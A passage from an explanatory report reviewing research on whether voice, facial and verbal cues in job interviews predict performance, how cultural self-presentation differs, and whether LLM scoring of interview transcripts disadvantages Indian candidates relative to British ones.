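Students who had not heard a word predicted performance about as well as students who had heard every answer, which suggests that body language carries some information. Adding the picture to the sound raised the correlation only from .33 to .36, or from 11% to 13% of the variation in performance. With 40 managers, a gain that small could easily be chance.

DeGroot and Motowidlo (1999), in *Why visual and vocal interview cues can affect interviewers' judgments*, measured pitch, speech rate, pauses and the variability of pitch and loudness, and combined them into one vocal score. The score correlated .18 with supervisors' ratings of job performance among 60 utility managers and .20 among 110 managers at a news publisher. In a sample of 110, a correlation of .20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about .37. A visual score, tested at the publisher,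 correlated .14, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It included physical attractiveness as well as smiling, gaze, gestures and posture, so the correlation partly reflects looks.

People's liking for the managers and trust in them explained the link between voice and performance. A manager whose voice inspires trust may get better work from a team, which is a real contribution. But the supervisor also hears that voice, and may rate the manager generously for the same reason an interviewer would. Motowidlo and Burnett had already suggested that interviewers and supervisors might make the same mistakes about the same cues, and a study that relies on supervisors' opinions cannot easily rule this out.

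Counting what people produce avoids this problem. The Swiss applicants whom Nguyen and Gatica-Perez filmed later recruited passers-by for psychology studies. *Social Perception in Personnel Selection* (Frauendorfer, 2013) reports their results in an article Frauendorfer wrote with Marianne Schmid Mast, Nguyen and Gatica-Perez. Eight of the 62 applicants dropped out, and the other 54 collected an average of 9.3 names an hour. Because the team had hired everybody, the sample included people whom an employer would have turned away.

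The professional recruiters' verdicts were unrelated to the number of names collected (−.02), although the recruiters had the video, a job description and the applicants' test results. Three vocal cues were better predictors: how long the applicant spoke, how often they paused, and how often they said "mhm" or "yes" while the recruiter was talking. Together they accounted for 14% of the variation in names collected, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Smiling, gazing and nodding accounted for 6%. In a sample of 54, any three cues will account for some variation by chance, and the standard adjustment for this reduces the vocal figure to about 9% and the visual figure to almost nothing.

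Recruiters preferred applicants who talked more, but those applicants tended to collect fewer names. Frauendorfer suggests that people who listen and keep their explanations short do better at the job. A negative c is therefore a realistic possibility, although in a sample this small the link between talking and poor results could be chance. The findings also transfer poorly to recorded interviews, where the candidate has no interviewer to say "mhm" to and the platform limits how long she can talk.

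Recruiters sometimes do better. In their review *The Impact of Nonverbal Behavior in the Job Interview*, Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast mention another of their studies, in which recruiters correctly inferred future job performance from 40 seconds of an interview.

*Observing Interviewees' Inner Self* (Heimann and Schmitz-Wilhelmy, 2024) provides the most useful comparison of words with delivery. It studies behaviour that makes a candidate seem genuine, using mock interviews with 181 employed people. Trained observers rated verbal cues, such as giving a clear opinion, avoiding vague answers and talking about emotions. They also rated expressive speech, gestures and facial expressions, which were so closely correlated that the researchers combined voice and body into one score. Other people rated the interviews, and the participants' supervisors rated their job performance.

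| Study | Cue | Correlation with interview rating | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot and Motowidlo, 110 managers | Voice | .20 | .20 |
| | Looks and body language | .21 | .14 |
| Frauendorfer, 54 street recruiters | Speaking time | .47 | −.26 |
| | Gaze | .36 | .09 |
| | Nodding | .22 | .21 |
| | Smiling | −.01 | .15 |
| Heimann and Schmitz-Wilhelmy, 181 employees | Words | .25 | .24 |
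| | Voice and body | .34 | .09 |

In the last of these studies, expressive delivery impressed interviewers more than the words did, but only the words were reliably related to job performance. Voice and body language correlated .34 with the interview ratings, which correlated .21 with performance. If voice and body language had no connection with performance beyond what the ratings captured, their correlation with performance would be about .07 (.34 × .21), close to the observed .09. For the words, the expected correlation was .05, but the observed one was .24. The interviewers evidently gave too little weight to the words, which were more informative about performance than delivery was.

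The published correlations also imply that the verbal cues alone account for 5.8% of the variation in job performance, and that adding voice and body cues raises this to about 6.5%. The added cues receive a negative weight, meaning that among people whose words were equally open, the more expressive ones performed slightly worse at work. The study covers only cues to authenticity, in a group of mostly graduate employees of European descent, and norms of expressiveness differ between cultures. It still comes closer than the other studies to the comparison an employer needs when choosing between text-only and multimodal scoring.

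One reason for the gap between influence and validity is that people misread what they see. Gifford, Ng and Wilkinson (1985), in *Nonverbal Cues in the Employment Interview*, showed silent recordings of 34 applicants for a real research job to 18 experienced interviewers. The interviewers' estimates of social skill correlated .29 with the applicants' own reports, but their estimates of motivation correlated only .09. The interviewers read smiling, gesturing and talking at length as signs of motivation. The applicants who described themselves as most motivated dressed more formally and leaned back in their chairs, which an interviewer could mistake for indifference.

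The interviewers' estimates of the two qualities correlated .87 with each other, while the applicants' own reports of them correlated only .28. The interviewers seem to have based both estimates on a single overall impression. Self-reports are imperfect, since applicants for a real job have a strong incentive to call themselves motivated, but that bias can't easily explain the difference.

### What voice and face add to a machine's score

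A model could predict job performance better than these interviewers if its developers trained it on reliable records of job performance instead of interview ratings. It would then give speaking time a negative weight for the street-recruiting job, even if recruiters preferred applicants who spoke more.

The personality models described earlier show how much this choice matters. Hickman and colleagues trained them on words, voice and face in 1,073 mock interviews. Models trained on observers' ratings of personality had some validity, and their scores predicted academic results, but there was little evidence that models trained on candidates' own reports were valid. The researchers worked at universities and had a grant from the US National Science Foundation, so they had no product to defend.

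*Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), a later study, found a similar gap. In it, 710 people answered eight questions on video, and models again used words, facial expressions and voice. The models accounted for 44% of the variation in interview ratings but only 12% of the variation in self-reported personality traits. Recordings seem to be much better evidence of what a stranger will think of a candidate than of how the candidate sees herself. Neither study measured job performance.

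Models that use every cue at once can't show what each kind contributes. To find out, researchers have to train a model on the words alone and see whether adding voice or face improves it. *Are automated video interviews smart enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) made this comparison for cognitive ability, also using mock interviews and with no vendor among the authors. Words predicted ability best, and adding voice or face did not improve the predictions. An employer who wants to estimate reasoning ability from an interview therefore has no reason to record how the candidate sounds or looks.

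A weakness of mock interviews is that no job is at stake. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) used data from real applicants to build models that score 15 competencies, such as dependability and problem solving. Four of its five authors worked for HireVue, including Nathan Mondragon, who had defended facial scoring in 2019. The models' scores correlated .66 on average with trained evaluators' ratings. Across five groups from client organisations, the scores correlated .24 with measures of job performance.

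A correlation of .24 is respectable for a transcript and accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance. It is not directly comparable with the .42 for structured interviews, because Sackett and colleagues corrected their estimates for flaws in the data and the .24 is uncorrected. The team also reports an average correlation of .58 between different competencies, which is more concerning. If dependability scores largely rise and fall with problem-solving scores, the models may be measuring something closer to the general quality of an answer than 15 separate skills.

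The HireVue study is good evidence that words alone can predict job performance. It did not test whether voice and face would improve the prediction, because the team left them out from the start. The team cited earlier research which had found that non-verbal cues could widen the differences between demographic groups, that some facial-image models worked less well on darker skin, and that applicants might object to having their faces analysed. These are reasons for caution whether or not the cues predict performance. The only figures for how much the cues improve prediction are still the company's own percentages from 2021.

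Supporters of multimodal scoring can reply that cognitive ability is the quality most likely to show in a transcript, and that personality and communication skill may be different. A transcript probably does lose information about how outgoing someone is. In Heimann and Schmitz-Wilhelmy's sample, scores on a verbal reasoning test were related to what people said but not reliably to how they said it, while extraversion showed the reverse pattern. Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast's review also finds that extraversion shows mostly in the voice.

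Extraversion correlated .37 with interview ratings in Heimann and Schmitz-Wilhelmy's study, but −.03 with job performance. Among the Swiss street recruiters, who had to approach strangers all day, the correlations were .36 and −.04, although the people who judged them had seen their extraversion scores. Two samples don't settle whether extraversion predicts performance, and older research does connect the two in jobs that depend on social contact. But these results suggest that a model could measure extraversion accurately from a voice and still be no better at choosing staff.

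DeGroot and Gooty (2009), in *Can nonverbal cues be used to make meaningful personality attributions*, take a more favourable view. They found that people draw conclusions about personality from sound or picture alone, no matter how structured the interview is, and argued that interviewers should treat the cues as information instead of pretending to ignore them. This advice is sensible for interviewers, who can't avoid hearing a candidate's voice, but less so for software, because its developers can leave the voice out.

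Candidates will also adapt to whatever a system rewards. Frauendorfer argues that faking can hide a real link between a cue and performance but cannot create a false one, because fakers only blur the pattern. This may hold while researchers are collecting data and applicants don't know which cues matter. But once a product scores eye contact and interview coaches teach it, a link that was real in the original sample can fade, and the vendor may not notice unless it keeps checking scores against later performance.

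Some evidence supports scoring voice in jobs that consist largely of talking to customers. DeGroot and Kluemper (2007), in *Evidence of predictive and incremental validity of personality factors*, studied 154 customer service employees and found that those with more attractive voices got higher interview ratings and also performed better. This fits HireVue's larger figure for jobs with customer contact. But an attractive voice is not necessarily a clear one. A direct test would score the same customer service applicants once from their words alone and once from their words and voice, then compare how well each score predicted how many of their callers had to ring again.

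## How self-presentation differs between cultures

A cue that predicts job performance in one country may mean something else in another. How much this matters depends on how far cultures differ in the way applicants behave and the way employers judge that behavior.

The main evidence on job applicants comes from five studies with 1,020 people in the United States and Hong Kong, reported in *Should Job Applicants Be Excited or Calm?* (Bencharit, Ho and colleagues, 2018). Four of them compared European Americans, Asian Americans of East Asian background and Hong Kong Chinese.

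### The feelings people want to show

The studies test a theory of ideal affect developed by co-author Tsai. It distinguishes the feelings people have from the feelings they want to have, and arranges pleasant feelings by how stirring they are, from calm, peacefulness and relaxation to excitement, enthusiasm and elation. According to the theory, culture influences which pleasant feelings people want more than it influences how they feel from day to day.

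Children seem to pick up these ideals early. *Cultural Variation in Social Judgments of Smiles* (Tsai, Blevins and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work that found more open, toothy smiles in best-selling American storybooks than in Taiwanese ones. In an experiment, preschoolers who heard a story about an excited character leaned more towards excitement in a later task than those who heard about a calm character, whether they were European American, Asian American or Taiwanese. Adults get similar lessons from careers websites. Bencharit and colleagues found American sites that tell job seekers to be excited and Chinese sites that tell them to stay calm.

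When an applicant shows the feelings that an employer values, the researchers call it an "ideal affect match", and they expect it to improve the applicant's chances. They had already seen a similar effect in a game where players decided how much money to share with a stranger. European Americans favoured excited-looking strangers over calm-looking ones more than Koreans did.

### What applicants wrote and how they smiled

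In the first study, 236 students applied online for two internships, one at an American company and one at a Chinese company. They wrote about themselves, their education and their experience, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they had wanted to convey various feelings. The researchers used LIWC, the word-counting program described earlier, to count words from a list of 69 excited words, such as "passion", and 23 calm ones, such as "harmony". They checked the matches by hand to remove false ones, such as "Excel" in "Microsoft Excel", which would otherwise have counted as an excited word.

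The second study repeated this in a laboratory with 174 students, entirely in English, and added a one-minute video introduction. Two trained coders counted the smiles in the first five seconds and classed each one as slight or strong. They coded only the first five seconds because smiles are hard to code once a person is talking.

The last column of the table gives the gap between European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese in standard deviations, calculated from the published means and confidence intervals. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary from the average. A minus sign means the Hong Kong figure was higher.

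| Measure | European American | Asian American | Hong Kong Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to convey excitement, online | 3.76 | 3.47 | 3.27 | 0.6 |
| Wish to convey excitement, laboratory | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.34 | 0.5 |
| Wish to convey calm, online | 2.76 | 2.77 | 3.36 | −0.8 |
| Wish to convey calm, laboratory | 2.71 | 2.93 | 3.02 | −0.4 |
| Excited words, online | 1.28% | 1.09% | 0.89% | 0.5 |
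| Excited words, laboratory | 1.33% | 1.15% | 0.75% | 0.8 |
| Strong smiles in five seconds | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The difference appeared in words as well as smiles. At the rates measured in the laboratory, a European American would use about four excited words in a 300-word application and a Hong Kong applicant about two. That difference is small to a reader, but a model that counts words could use it. The evidence is firmer for words than for smiles. The overall test for group differences in type of smile narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .07), although the direct comparison of strong smiles between European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese passed it.

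Hong Kong applicants wanted to convey calm more than European Americans did, yet they used no more calm words and gave no more slight smiles. In every group, calm words made up 0.1% or less of an application on average. Bencharit and colleagues suggest that people may convey calm through the loudness, pitch, rhythm and speed of their speech, which the study did not measure. If so, a transcript would lose much of the Hong Kong applicants' calm while keeping much of the American applicants' excitement.

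Ideal affect explains only part of these results. Students who valued excitement more also wanted to convey it more, but this accounted for less than a fifth of the link between cultural group and the wish to convey excitement. How much students valued excitement did not predict how many excited words they used or how strongly they smiled. The researchers suggest that words and smiles may be more automatic than answers to a questionnaire.

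Language is another possible explanation. The Hong Kong students in the laboratory wrote in English, and people may use fewer emotional words in a second language. The researchers note that the pattern was much the same online, where some of the Hong Kong students wrote in Chinese. But most of the online applications from Hong Kong were also in English, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of language. The cause may matter little to an applicant, since a scorer that rewards enthusiastic wording would penalise them either way.

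### Whom people would hire

In the third study, 185 working adults aged 31 to 55, not necessarily managers, imagined hiring for one of the internships and described their ideal applicant. European Americans rated the ideal applicant higher on excitement (4.02 out of 5) than on calm (3.57), while Hong Kong Chinese rated calm (3.82) higher than excitement (3.33). Asian Americans rated the two about equally. European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese differed by about one standard deviation on excitement, the largest excitement gap in any of the studies.

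People may describe one ideal and hire another, so Bencharit and colleagues next showed participants videos of applicants. In each set, three young men with similar qualifications applied for the internship. The excited man smiled with his mouth open, spoke fast and emphatically, and moved his head a lot. The calm man smiled with his mouth closed and spoke slowly and melodically. The neutral man did not smile. The researchers showed the videos to 125 MBA students, and then to 300 employees of an American company at its annual staff retreat. Tsai and colleagues had already shown the same videos to 198 adults, whose responses are in the last two rows of this table.

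| Who chose | Excited | Calm | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 European American MBA students | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| 25 Asian American MBA students | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| 42 Hong Kong Chinese MBA students | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 300 employees of an American company | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| 98 European American adults | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| 100 Hong Kong Chinese adults | 29% | 44% | 27% |

The cultural difference was clearest among the 198 adults. European Americans' odds of choosing the excited man were about twice those of Hong Kong Chinese. The employees also preferred him, rating him about 0.4 standard deviations above the calm man. But there was no comparable company in Hong Kong, so this result shows an American preference but doesn't establish a cultural difference. The employees watched the videos together on one screen, so they all saw the men in the same order.

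The MBA results are weaker than the article's summary suggests. European American students chose the excited and calm men about equally often. Their rate of choosing the excited man differed from the Hong Kong students' by eight percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. European Americans did rate the excited man higher than Hong Kong students did (p = .03), but the broader test of whether culture changed the ratings of the excited and calm men was not significant (p = .23).

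All these choices also depend on the same six videos. The American set showed Americans speaking English and the Hong Kong set showed Hong Kong men speaking Cantonese, so the two groups judged different people. The researchers checked that the men seemed equally qualified, but one of them may have been more likeable for some other reason.

The scripts also exaggerated the contrast. Calm words made up 3.88% of what the calm men said, around fifty times the rate in the students' own applications, while the excited men used excited words at a little over three times the normal rate. An applicant who keeps mentioning calm and relaxation may sound odd to an interviewer from any culture. Words, voice, face and movement all varied together, so the videos cannot show whether someone reading a transcript would have made the same choice.

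### What people read into a smile

Tsai and colleagues also tested smiles separately from words. In their first experiment, 65 European American and 68 Hong Kong Chinese students rated how extraverted computer-generated faces looked on a five-point scale. Both groups rated faces with an open, excited smile as more extraverted than faces with a closed, calm smile, but the difference was larger for European Americans (1.16 points) than for Hong Kong Chinese (0.49 points). This gap between the groups was 0.8 standard deviations. It was smaller for photographs of real faces (0.3) and Facebook profiles (0.55), but in the same direction.

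These extraversion ratings followed the same pattern for white and Asian faces, and for men and women, so raters seem to have responded to the expression itself. An employer with no prejudice against an ethnic group could therefore still undervalue applicants from a culture where people smile less broadly.

Both groups thought the computer-generated faces with calm smiles looked more competent. In the study of job applicants, neither group saw any real difference in competence between the excited, calm and neutral men. European Americans chose the excited man more often because they thought he was more extraverted. Once the researchers accounted for ratings of extraversion and other traits, the difference between the groups' choices was no longer statistically significant.

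Tsai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which extraversion correlated only .09 with job performance across several kinds of work, and .15 in sales. The preference for excitement was therefore based on a trait that only weakly predicts performance in most jobs.

Recognising an emotion is different from deciding what it says about a person. People in different cultures are fairly similar in their ability to recognise emotional expressions. However, they recognise emotion better in members of their own group (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002, cited in Bencharit et al.). If a scoring model is trained on ratings from people in only one country, those raters will probably misread candidates from elsewhere more often.

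But raters can also recognise an emotion correctly and still draw different conclusions from it. American and Hong Kong viewers agreed that the excited man was excited, but they disagreed more about the neutral man. Hong Kong viewers rated him as more extraverted, agreeable and dominant than American viewers did. Tsai and colleagues report that Hong Kong viewers mostly saw him as calm, although Bencharit and colleagues write that most viewers in both places saw him as neutral. Either way, not smiling seems to have hurt his ratings more with Americans.

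Comparisons with other countries show that these differences don't follow a simple divide between East and West. In research that Tsai and colleagues review, Chinese and German participants thought smiling people more intelligent than unsmiling ones, while Iranian and Japanese participants thought them less intelligent. Americans associated more smiling with being more trustworthy, but Japanese participants associated it with being less so. People in countries with more corruption trusted smiling faces less.

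In another comparison, French Canadians took wrinkling around the eyes as a sign that a smile was genuine, but people in Gabon did not. This matters for the personality models described earlier, which use smile measurements. A program could measure the muscles perfectly in both places and still be wrong to interpret the measurements the same way.

### Self-promotion and modesty

Applicants also differ in how openly they claim credit. *Self-promoting and modest job applicants in different cultures* (Schmid Mast, Frauendorfer and Popovic, 2011) tested how recruiters react to this. The participants were 44 professionals in Switzerland and 40 in Canada, all native French speakers, so that any difference between the countries would not simply reflect language. Each recruiter watched one of two videos of the same Swiss actor applying for a job as a human resources consultant.

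The actor's career history was the same in both videos. When the interviewer mentioned a very good reference, the self-promoting applicant said that he was excellent in everything he did. The modest applicant shyly thanked the interviewer, admitted that he had been unsure of himself at first, and wondered whether he deserved so many compliments.

The full results are in the thesis by Frauendorfer, a co-author. On average, Canadian recruiters put the likelihood of hiring the self-promoter at 54%, compared with 21% for the modest applicant. Swiss recruiters gave 29% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the published statistics, the difference between countries in how much self-promotion helped accounts for about 10% of the variation in ratings, after excluding the other effects in the analysis. Recruiters who saw the self-promoter rated him as more competent, which explained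 most of his advantage.

The team had expected Swiss culture to value modesty. The Swiss recruiters gave much less credit for self-promotion, but they did not prefer the modest applicant. A Belgian study cited in the article, Lievens and Peeters (2008), also found that self-promotion had little connection with interview results. Canada and the United States may therefore be unusual in how much they reward self-promotion, and a model trained on North American ratings could apply that preference in places where human recruiters don't share it.

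The "modest" applicant also hesitated, filled his pauses with "um", leaned forward tensely and fidgeted, which many viewers would call nervousness. His video ran for six and a half minutes instead of five. Schmid Mast and her co-authors acknowledge that recruiters in both countries may simply have thought he performed badly. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how recruiters would treat an applicant who spoke fluently and at ease but gave the team the credit, and it cannot show whether Swiss and Canadian recruiters interpret pauses differently.

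In *Intended Self-Presentation Tactics in Job Interviews*, Sandal and colleagues (2014) asked 3,509 university students in ten countries how they would present themselves in a job interview. The survey covered four tactics: assertiveness, individual excellence, accommodation and pointing out obstacles. Answers differed between countries on all four, most of all on individual excellence and pointing out obstacles.

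Students in the survey attached more importance to the tactics if they came from cultures that emphasise belonging to a group, getting ahead and respecting rank, and from countries with wider gaps in income. This is nearly the opposite of the natural expectation that self-promotion would be strongest in cultures that prize the individual. Sandal and colleagues report that the American sample was the exception to this pattern. The psychologist Yeung, in *Making an impression*, describes the American scores as "remarkably high" on all four tactics.

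*Personal values and intended self-presentation during job interviews* (Bye et al., 2010) reports a similar pattern in a smaller survey of 1,474 students in Germany, Ghana, Norway and Turkey. Ghanaian and Turkish students scored higher on intended impression management than Norwegian and German students. Students who planned more impression management also tended to value achievement, security and benevolence, a mixture that doesn't suggest mere boastfulness.

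Both surveys measure intentions, and students in different countries who plan to stress their achievements may describe them very differently. Accommodation is also hardly boasting, so a high overall score need not mean a lot of self-praise. Still, the results count against any general rule that non-Western applicants are modest. Modesty might explain why LLMs gave Indian transcripts lower scores than British ones in *Invisible Filters*, but somebody would have to test that.

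### How large the differences are

A difference between the averages of two groups can be real and still say little about any one applicant. If d is the gap in standard deviations and both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the higher group scores above a randomly chosen member of the lower one is

P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With no difference, P is 50%. The gap of 0.5 for strong smiles gives 64%, and the gap of 0.8 for excited words in the laboratory gives 71%. These are rough figures, because counts of words and smiles don't follow a bell curve closely. They do show how often a guess based on the group would be wrong. In more than a quarter of such pairs, the Hong Kong applicant would use more excited words than the European American.

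The same gap can still have a large effect on who passes a screening. If an employer scores applicants on one cue and sets a pass mark that 20% of the higher-scoring group reach, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations would mean that only about 9% of the lower-scoring group reach it. A real interview score combines many cues, so the effect would normally be smaller. But employers often use these scores to reject most of a large pool, and a difference in averages reduces the lower-scoring group's relative chance of passing most when the pass mark is high.

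Individuals also vary a lot within each culture. In the study of ideal applicants, cultural group alone accounted for 17% of the variation in how excited people wanted the applicant to be. Adding how much each person valued excitement raised this to 41%. Some of the increase may come from people who tend to give high ratings on any question. This would also explain why people who valued excitement wanted a calmer applicant too, which the theory does not predict. Even so, an applicant's chances may depend as much on the interviewer as on the country.

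The theory also predicts that Hong Kong Chinese value calm more than European Americans do, but European Americans valued it at least as much in all of Bencharit and colleagues' comparisons. In two of the four studies by Tsai and colleagues, the groups did not differ in how much they valued excitement, yet they still judged smiles differently. Ideal affect therefore explains some individual reactions better than it explains the differences between the groups.

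Students wanted to convey the same feelings, and used excited words at much the same rate, whether they were applying to the Chinese company or the American one. All the groups smiled slightly more for the American company, so they had noticed the difference between the companies. Asian Americans mostly fell between the other two groups whichever company they were applying to. They seem to have had a blended style of their own, which they did not adapt to the employer.

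However, no job was at stake, and the advertisements indicated the company's country with little more than a flag, a location, a photograph and the names of the company and its hiring manager. A real applicant who needs the work, has read advice about American interviews and can re-record answers may adapt much more. Bencharit and colleagues conclude that their findings support advising people to show enthusiasm for American jobs and calm for Chinese ones. Applicants who know this advice would have an advantage over those who don't, and an employer could mistake their knowledge for motivation.

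The choice of participants may have made the cultural gap look larger than it would be in a real pool of applicants. In the two studies of applicants, European Americans had to have parents born in the United States or Canada, and Asian Americans had to have two parents born in East Asia. These rules make the comparison cleaner but exclude many people with mixed backgrounds. However, the Asian Americans in these studies were fairly used to American life, which may have made the gap look smaller.

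The internships all involved dealing with clients, so a lively manner may matter more in them than it would for a data analyst. Every applicant in the hiring videos was a man, as was the actor in the Swiss and Canadian experiment. Schmid Mast and her co-authors chose a man because earlier research had found that people judge women more harshly for promoting themselves. A woman from a culture that expects modesty could therefore face two expectations at once, and neither experiment tested how they would combine.

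These experiments leave out people like the imaginary web designer. An employer could not infer from her Nigerian accent whether she values excitement or calm, or how she learned to talk about her own work. Ghana is the nearest country to Nigeria that can be named here from the surveys by Bye and Sandal's teams. Students there planned to do more to manage the impression they made than students in Norway or Germany did. That result may not apply to Nigeria, but an employer who raised her score to make up for an assumed African modesty could be correcting for a difference that doesn't exist.

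## Whether a transcript removes cultural differences

A transcript contains no smile, pitch or accent, so an employer might hope that scoring it also leaves out the cultural differences that come with them. That depends on where the differences are. Suppose that a score based on the whole recording is credit for wording, W, plus credit for delivery, D. The gap between two groups' average scores is then

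gap from the recording = gap in W + gap in D

A scorer that receives only the transcript gives no credit for delivery, but it does receive the speech recogniser's mistakes. If E is their effect on the score, then

gap from the transcript = gap in W + gap in E

Real scorers don't simply add words and delivery together. The sums are still useful because they help separate the different things people can mean when they say that a transcript "hides" cultural differences.

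A transcript removes cultural differences in scores if the groups differ only in delivery. If they differ in wording, the differences remain but their source is hidden. The recruiter sees a low score for clarity, with no voice or face to suggest that the candidate learned to tell stories in another culture. A transcript can also widen the gap by leaving out delivery that would have helped. For example, candidates who lose 0.4 points for modest wording but gain 0.3 for a calm, assured voice are 0.1 points behind on the recording and 0.4 behind on the transcript.

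Hong Kong students used fewer words expressing excitement in their applications than European Americans did, so the groups can differ in wording. To find out how much this affects a machine's scores, researchers have to test the machine on transcripts from different countries.

### Indian and British transcripts

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao and co-authors did this with interviews from 200 job seekers. Half were students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university in India, who reported professional fluency in English. The other half lived in the United Kingdom or Ireland, spoke English as their first language, and were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Everyone recorded an introduction and answers to four questions drawn at random from a pool on topics such as work experience, leadership and career goals. Some recordings had technical problems,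 which left 99 transcripts from the Indian group and 95 from the UK and Ireland group.

OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders like "Person X". They then used two LLMs that newer models have since replaced, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers told each model to act as a recruiter filling an unspecified professional job and not to speculate about the candidate's background. The models rated a list of statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these ratings into scores for hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

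The median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the British ones. To test the difference, Rao and co-authors used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every transcript in one group with every transcript in the other. Here that makes 99 × 95 = 9,405 pairs. The test statistic counts the pairs in which the Indian transcript scored higher, with a tie counting as half. For GPT-4o's hireability scores it was 2,284.5, and

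2,284.5 / 9,405 ≈ 0.24

An Indian transcript therefore outscored a British one about 24% of the time. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%. The same calculation gives these results for all four scores:

| Score | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 24% | 20% |
| Positive impression | 23% | 20% |
| Storytelling | 21% | 25% |
| Self-promotion | 39% | 47% |

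If the scores followed a bell curve, 24% would correspond to a gap of about one standard deviation, which is larger than any of the gaps in words or smiles between the American and Hong Kong students. With that gap, if the pass mark were set so that 20% of the British candidates passed, only about 3% of the Indian candidates would.

The results give little support to the obvious explanation, modesty. Modesty should show most in self-promotion, which had the smallest gap. Gemini's self-promotion scores did not differ significantly between the groups. GPT-4o's did overall, but not on the statement that candidates talked proudly about their experience or education.

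The gap was much wider for storytelling. The models scored whether the candidate told a clear and concise story, which the prompt defined as one that covers the situation, the task, the action and the result. Interview coaches teach this format. A candidate who doesn't know it may tell the story in a different order and lose points, even if she is willing to praise herself.

The candidates' names cannot have caused the gap, because the transcripts no longer contained them. Rao and co-authors tested the effect of names separately by inserting them into 50 of the Indian transcripts. They made eight versions of each transcript, with names that varied by the gender, region (North or South India) and caste (upper or lower) they suggested, and GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Region and caste made no significant difference. Gender had a small effect on hireability (p = .031) and positive impression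 (p = .034), but follow-up comparisons between men's and women's names found no significant difference.

But all the names were Indian, so this experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would have scored the same transcript higher under a British name. A later test on résumés, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), also found no overall effect of names, though individual results could be erratic. The model Nemotron initially scored a résumé for a senior legal job 88 under both the names Sneha Yadav and Sneha Jha, but then scored it 78 under Yadav and 55 under Jha.

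### What the regression explains

Rao and co-authors next looked for language features that might explain the gap. They used a regression to predict each score from the candidate's region and five measurements of the transcript: average sentence length, reading ease, word variety, the share of hedging words such as "perhaps", and the share of assertive words such as "clearly".

The region term for hireability was 0.44, meaning that a British transcript would be expected to score 0.44 points higher than an Indian one with the same five measurements. The term was 0.49 for positive impression, 0.83 for storytelling and 0.28 for self-promotion. The two sets of transcripts must therefore differ in some way that the five measurements don't capture.

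The researchers also concluded that LLMs may penalise long sentences, which could hurt people who speak the formal English common in Indian universities. The coefficient for sentence length was indeed negative: each extra word in the average sentence cost 0.014 points of hireability. But the formula for reading ease, which is in the same regression, already includes sentence length:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

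The coefficient for reading ease was −0.016, so harder text scored higher. Suppose that the average sentence becomes one word longer while the words themselves stay as long as before. The candidate loses 0.014 points directly. Reading ease falls by 1.015, which gives back 0.016 × 1.015 points, and the total effect is

−0.014 + 0.016 × 1.015 ≈ 0.002

The two effects nearly cancel, so even ten extra words per sentence would change the hireability score by only about 0.02 points. The other three scores show the same pattern. The evidence for a penalty on long sentences is therefore weak. Sentence length in a transcript of speech also depends on where the recogniser puts full stops.

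The remaining effect comes from longer words. Adding an average of 0.1 syllables per word lowers reading ease by about 8.5 points and raises the predicted hireability score by about 0.14.

Another puzzling result of the regression is that a greater variety of words went with lower scores for storytelling and self-promotion. The researchers measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, a ratio that falls as people talk for longer and repeat themselves. Low variety may therefore be a sign of a long answer, and the models may have scored longer answers higher. The regression did not include the length of the answers, so if the British candidates said more, part of the 0.44 could be due to that.

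### Culture, language or experience

The two groups differed in much more than culture. The Indian participants were all students under 24, while half of the British participants were 30 or older and 36 of the 100 were not students, so many of the British participants probably had more work experience to talk about. All the British participants answered in their first language, and 64 of them were women, compared with 42 of the Indian participants.

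Rao and co-authors acknowledge that the groups differ in age and experience. They still find the gap concerning because both groups were "randomly selected job seekers", but that description is too strong for students at one university and volunteers from a research website.

The interviews also had no human ratings, so nobody knows whether the two groups gave equally good answers. The gap may reflect a real difference in their answers rather than measurement bias. For example, a 20-year-old who has never had a job may have less to say about leadership.

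Comparing the Indian students with only the British students would be an easy first check. A better check would be to have recruiters in both countries rate both sets of answers. If the Indian recruiters also preferred the British answers, weaker performance would be the more likely explanation. If only the British recruiters preferred them, the LLMs would seem to be scoring Indian candidates by British norms.

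In the study, LLM scores for candidates from different countries stayed far apart even after the researchers removed names, voices and faces. Using a transcript therefore does not make the scores equal, but the study does not establish how much of the gap was unfair.

### Mistakes in the transcript

Some of the gap could have come from the speech recogniser. Rao and co-authors reviewed 30% of their transcripts by hand and found that most errors were in names, which they had replaced anyway. They accept that subtler errors may have remained, particularly in the Indian transcripts.

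Allison Koenecke, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, told Axios that a biased speech model leads to different outcomes for different people, even though using the same model for everyone seems fair. She gave HireVue as an example. Mike Hudy, the company's chief science officer, replied that its assessments help ensure employers judge candidates only on job-related grounds.

Koenecke's argument holds only if the recogniser makes more mistakes with some groups and those mistakes change the scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, using one human and four automatic methods. They then trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript. They compared people who spoke English as a second language with those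 who did not, people of colour with white people, and men with women.

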